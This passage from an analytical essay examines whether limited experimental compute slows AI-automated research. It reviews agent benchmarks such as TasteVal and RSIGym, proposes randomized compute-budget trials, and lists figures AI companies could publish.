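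Steady gains with spending would support the view that inference compute is scarce, at least up to 100 attempts. Two settings aren't enough to tell whether the gains are about to stop, as they do when coverage plateaus, so a real experiment would need several more.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5 with four amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, the model needed less experimental compute to reach a given score. Moving from the maximum ordinary setting to a version that kept thinking during experiments made it about 1.38 times as efficient with experiments and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency figure ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last increase in reasoning may not have improved efficiency.

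The extra thinking also changed how the model chose its tests. It often predicted a numerical result before an experiment and listed the conditions for stopping early, and it searched the literature much more widely. Some of what looks like poor taste may therefore result from too little reasoning.

If an agent makes more discoveries only when it is given more tests, it may have had too few, or it may have been wasting the ones it had. Suppose it has 100 ideas, of which 5 work, and can run only 10 tests. If it chooses no better than chance, it will find 0.5 working ideas on average, while testing all 100 would find all 5. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask experts to each pick 10 ideas from the same list. If the experts typically find 3 that work, the agent was choosing badly. If they also find about 0.5, the field needs more tests or a new way to predict results.

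*TasteVal* comes close to this comparison. At least two experts attempted each task with the same budget and the same model writing their code, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. They measured taste by how much experimental compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Unlike the imaginary experts, these experts had to come up with their own ideas, so the result reflects skill at both proposing experiments and choosing among them.

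The same runs could appear to show a sharp acceleration or none, depending on which measure a study reports. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency with experiments has doubled about every 3 months, while the quality of their final solutions, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Models are therefore getting much quicker at matching the experts' results, but their final solutions are improving more slowly.

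### Trials that ration compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Promising projects would then be no more likely to get extra compute, so spending would not follow success. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better training data.

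They accept that some of this may be impractical. Testing an idea at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. A commenter doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study specific barriers to automation, such as how much data AI systems need to learn a task. But ordinary research can't replace experiments with random budgets, because laboratories normally give more compute to the projects they expect to succeed.

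Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly restricts human researchers' compute. Trials with AI agents are easier to run. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents improve a smaller model by buying training, evaluation and other services with a fixed budget. Doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the results in three of the four cases tested. That's weak evidence, because if the extra money made no difference and each result were equally likely to rise or fall, at least three of the four would improve about 31% of the time.

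Researchers also need to record which limit each agent reached. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), 16 agents each had 32 million tokens and a spending limit of $280. The spending limit held back twelve of them, so a larger token allowance would probably have made little difference to those twelve. The team also found that its original accounting had missed more than half of the agents' computation.

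Agents with the same budget can run into different limits. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude left much of its money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money with about 100 hours left, according to R&D World. Faster reasoning would only have made GPT-5.6 Sol run out sooner.

Unspent money doesn't prove that an agent had all it needed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 95 runs used less than a quarter of their computing budget, yet each completed all 40 permitted experiments. The agents had chosen cheaper methods and might have done better with more expensive ones.

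Cunningham and colleagues suggest a broader trial, in which AI companies would randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents in place of human staff. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run but would do little to settle how well reasoning replaces experiments. In the production function from the discussion of experiments, with equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41% if *ρ* is 0 and by 38% if *ρ* is −0.4. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart, even though the first value implies no ceiling on progress and the second implies a low one. With ten times the researchers, the two predictions differ by about 30%. Managers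 would have to imagine a tenfold increase, but a trial with AI agents could test one directly.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, who thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster if AI labour were abundant. Their guesses are so uncertain that they fit both a severe shortage of experiments and a fairly mild one.

### What companies could publish

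AI companies already hold much of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish figures that include the following.

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Efficiency of algorithms at several scales | Whether the improvements depend on large training runs |
| Spending on experiments and on inference, by research area and over time | Which inputs are growing, and how much experiments hold back automated research |
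| Research staff by seniority and role | Growth in human effort |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | AI's direct contribution |
| Progress by agents, people and mixed teams at different budgets | Where each one's returns diminish |

The spending figures would be especially useful. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs that achieves its goals, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. A company that spent 60% of its research budget on experimental compute would then get about 0.6% more research effort from 1% more of that compute. But companies choose this mix based on their beliefs, so if a company was wrong about its bottleneck, its figures would reflect the mistake. Annual figures also can't show whether a company chose its experiments well.

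Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider staff numbers, the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending relatively easy for companies to track. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more work. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect companies but would be of little use for separating the explanations, because staff, chips and model quality have all been rising together, and differences between companies are one of the few ways to tell their effects apart.

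### From checkable problems to open-ended research

Most of these designs rely on problems with a reliable score, which much of science lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant.

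Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets that it thought resembled the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score badly. An agent's progress without a score therefore depends partly on how well it can invent a substitute. The experiment with 100 open problems wouldn't measure that ability.

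Even these tasks had a hidden score that the agent could try to guess. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents may speed up narrow work such as improving efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement. It describes plans to keep testing agents on open-ended research at regular intervals.

Those tests would show more about the causes if they also varied one input at a time. For example, agents could work on each of 20 open-ended projects once with a small test budget and once with a large one, and experts could grade the 40 papers without knowing which budget each one had. If two reviewers spent 16 hours each on every paper, grading would cost about $150,000 at *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour for experts' time. Expert reviewers disagree so often that 20 pairs of papers would be enough to detect only a large effect.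 But if a larger test budget clearly helped on checkable problems and made no visible difference on the open-ended projects, it would be a mistake to assume that more experiments would speed up open-ended research.
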